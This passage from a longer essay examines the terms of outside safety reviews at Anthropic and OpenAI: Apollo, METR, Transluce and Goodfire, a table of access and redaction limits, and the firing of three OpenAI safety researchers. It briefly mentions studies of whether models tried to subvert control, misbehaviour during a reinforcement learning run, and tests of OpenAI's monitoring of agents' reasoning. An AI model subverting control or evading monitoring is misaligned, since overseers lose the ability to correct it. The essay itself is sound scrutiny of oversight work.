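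The tiers could also mislead readers if Anthropic simply calls everyone in them an outside evaluator. When Anthropic can stop a first-tier evaluator from publishing, a favourable report is weak evidence even if the evaluator is completely honest. For example, if honest evaluators would clear 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and the company blocked every unfavourable report, the public would see only favourable ones. Readers who knew how many evaluations had taken place could still treat each favourable report as nine times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. But a reader who does not know that reports were blocked can't treat their absence as a warning. Anthropic could easily fix this by announcing every first-tier evaluation when it starts.

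### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's November terms differ for each of its four assessors. All four get more time or better access in some respects than the August investigators did, but none has the employee-level access that Altman promised.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. It will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. It plans two reports that will include the questions it could not assess. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

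Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

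Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes and rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it controls least. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. A refusal is a warning if OpenAI readily confirms harmless facts, but readers can learn little from it if OpenAI refuses often and for all sorts of reasons.

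METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can test saved versions of the model, which it could not do with the main model in August. But OpenAI chose the run, and it acknowledges in its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed on a broader test of the monitoring system, provided they can settle its scope.

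Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi, it can't publicly share results about internal-only models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so a similar model could fail badly in Transluce's assessment without the public finding out. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader follow-up work in early 2027.

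Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make its assessor another offer.

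thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The August agreement had also left out OpenAI's conduct. In both cases outsiders can report extensively on the models and very little on the people who decide how to train and contain them.

The table compares the terms of four of these reviews.

| Review | Access | What the company can keep out of print | What reviewers can say about the gaps |
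|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the July attack | Six days, data on request, no main model | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Whether important information is missing |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Everything beyond a broad summary, plus sensitive details | That redactions were possible, but not what they were |
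| METR at Anthropic from October | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrowly defined categories | That a redaction is unjustified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, with approved staff | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | How cuts and refusals limit the conclusions |

OpenAI defends its terms as a start. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, and a first pilot is a reasonable way to find out what goes wrong. But readers in 2026 still have to judge the reports by the access the assessors had when they wrote them.

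### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

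A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with that person to delete messages automatically.

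The researchers say that OpenAI used this as a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post at length. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied having shared any company secrets. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

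Both sides have an obvious interest in being believed, since OpenAI would look much worse if it had punished people for helping a safety review, and the researchers' careers would suffer if they had leaked secrets. Neither has published evidence that settles the matter. The deleted messages are weak evidence for OpenAI's account, because people who work on security often set messages to delete in innocent conversations. Even if a leaker were twice as likely as an innocent researcher to do this, a reader who initially put the chance of a leak at 20% should raise it only to 33%. Deleting the messages may also have destroyed the best evidence that the researchers did nothing wrong.

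All three researchers had expressed alarm in public while they still worked at OpenAI, which modestly supports the company's claim that it tolerates criticism. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Korbak as saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But a company can tolerate public complaints and still react differently when staff work closely with outsiders who might publish.

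The two accounts agree that contact with outsiders was central to the dismissals, and that is enough to affect later reviews, whichever account is right about the rest. OpenAI has not told its critics what contact was allowed, and an employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong has a reason to tell an assessor less. In its October proposal for evaluators' terms, METR asked for private interviews with staff, which would reduce the risk for anyone who wanted to speak.

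OpenAI's approved list could help the employees on it, since they can hardly be accused of talking to an assessor without permission. It doesn't help someone who has noticed a problem but isn't on the list. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the problem with that person, and if Apollo later asks OpenAI to confirm a remark, OpenAI may be able to guess who made it.

The dismissed researchers say that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They may well be angry with their former employer, but readers can check their argument against the published terms. Readers have to take Balesni's word, however, that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them in public.
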